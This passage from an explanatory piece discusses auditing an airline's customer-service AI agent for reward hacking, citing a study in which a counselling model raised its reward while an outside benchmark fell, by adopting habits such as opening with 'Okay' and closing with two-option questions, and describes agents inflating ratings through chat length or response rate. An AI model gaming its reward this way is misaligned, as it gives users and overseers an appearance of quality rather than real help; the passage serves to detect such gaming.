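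If the share of refunds that arrived had risen to 95%, that would have been a good reason for the last turns to improve, so the airline should also compare chats with the same outcome. It should check chat length and the response rate too, since an agent can raise its average rating by changing either.

A smaller study beforehand could show how customers' feelings during a chat relate to their closing ratings. It could copy the design of *Understanding the relationship between retrospective soundscape attributes and continuous pleasantness and eventfulness* (2026), in which listeners continuously reported how pleasant and eventful a 30-second sound was, then rated it again straight afterwards. Comparing the two can show which part of the continuous record comes closest to the later rating.

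Baldo and colleagues relied on the same warning sign as this audit, an outside score that falls while the reward rises. In the single-reply version of their counselling experiment, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training, while the reward kept rising. They found the problem by reading the replies. About 60% now began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start, and many ended with a question that offered two options. An airline could search its agent's last turns for habits like these.

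Fixing the habits that an audit finds may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of the bad habits to the reward model's training data and retrained the counsellor. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data, but the benchmark score rose and fell as before, and the counsellor's bad habits were mostly different ones. The airline would need to repeat the audit after every round of training. It would also need to keep the second measure out of the reward and avoid using it too often to choose between versions of the agent, since Goodhart's law applies to that measure too.
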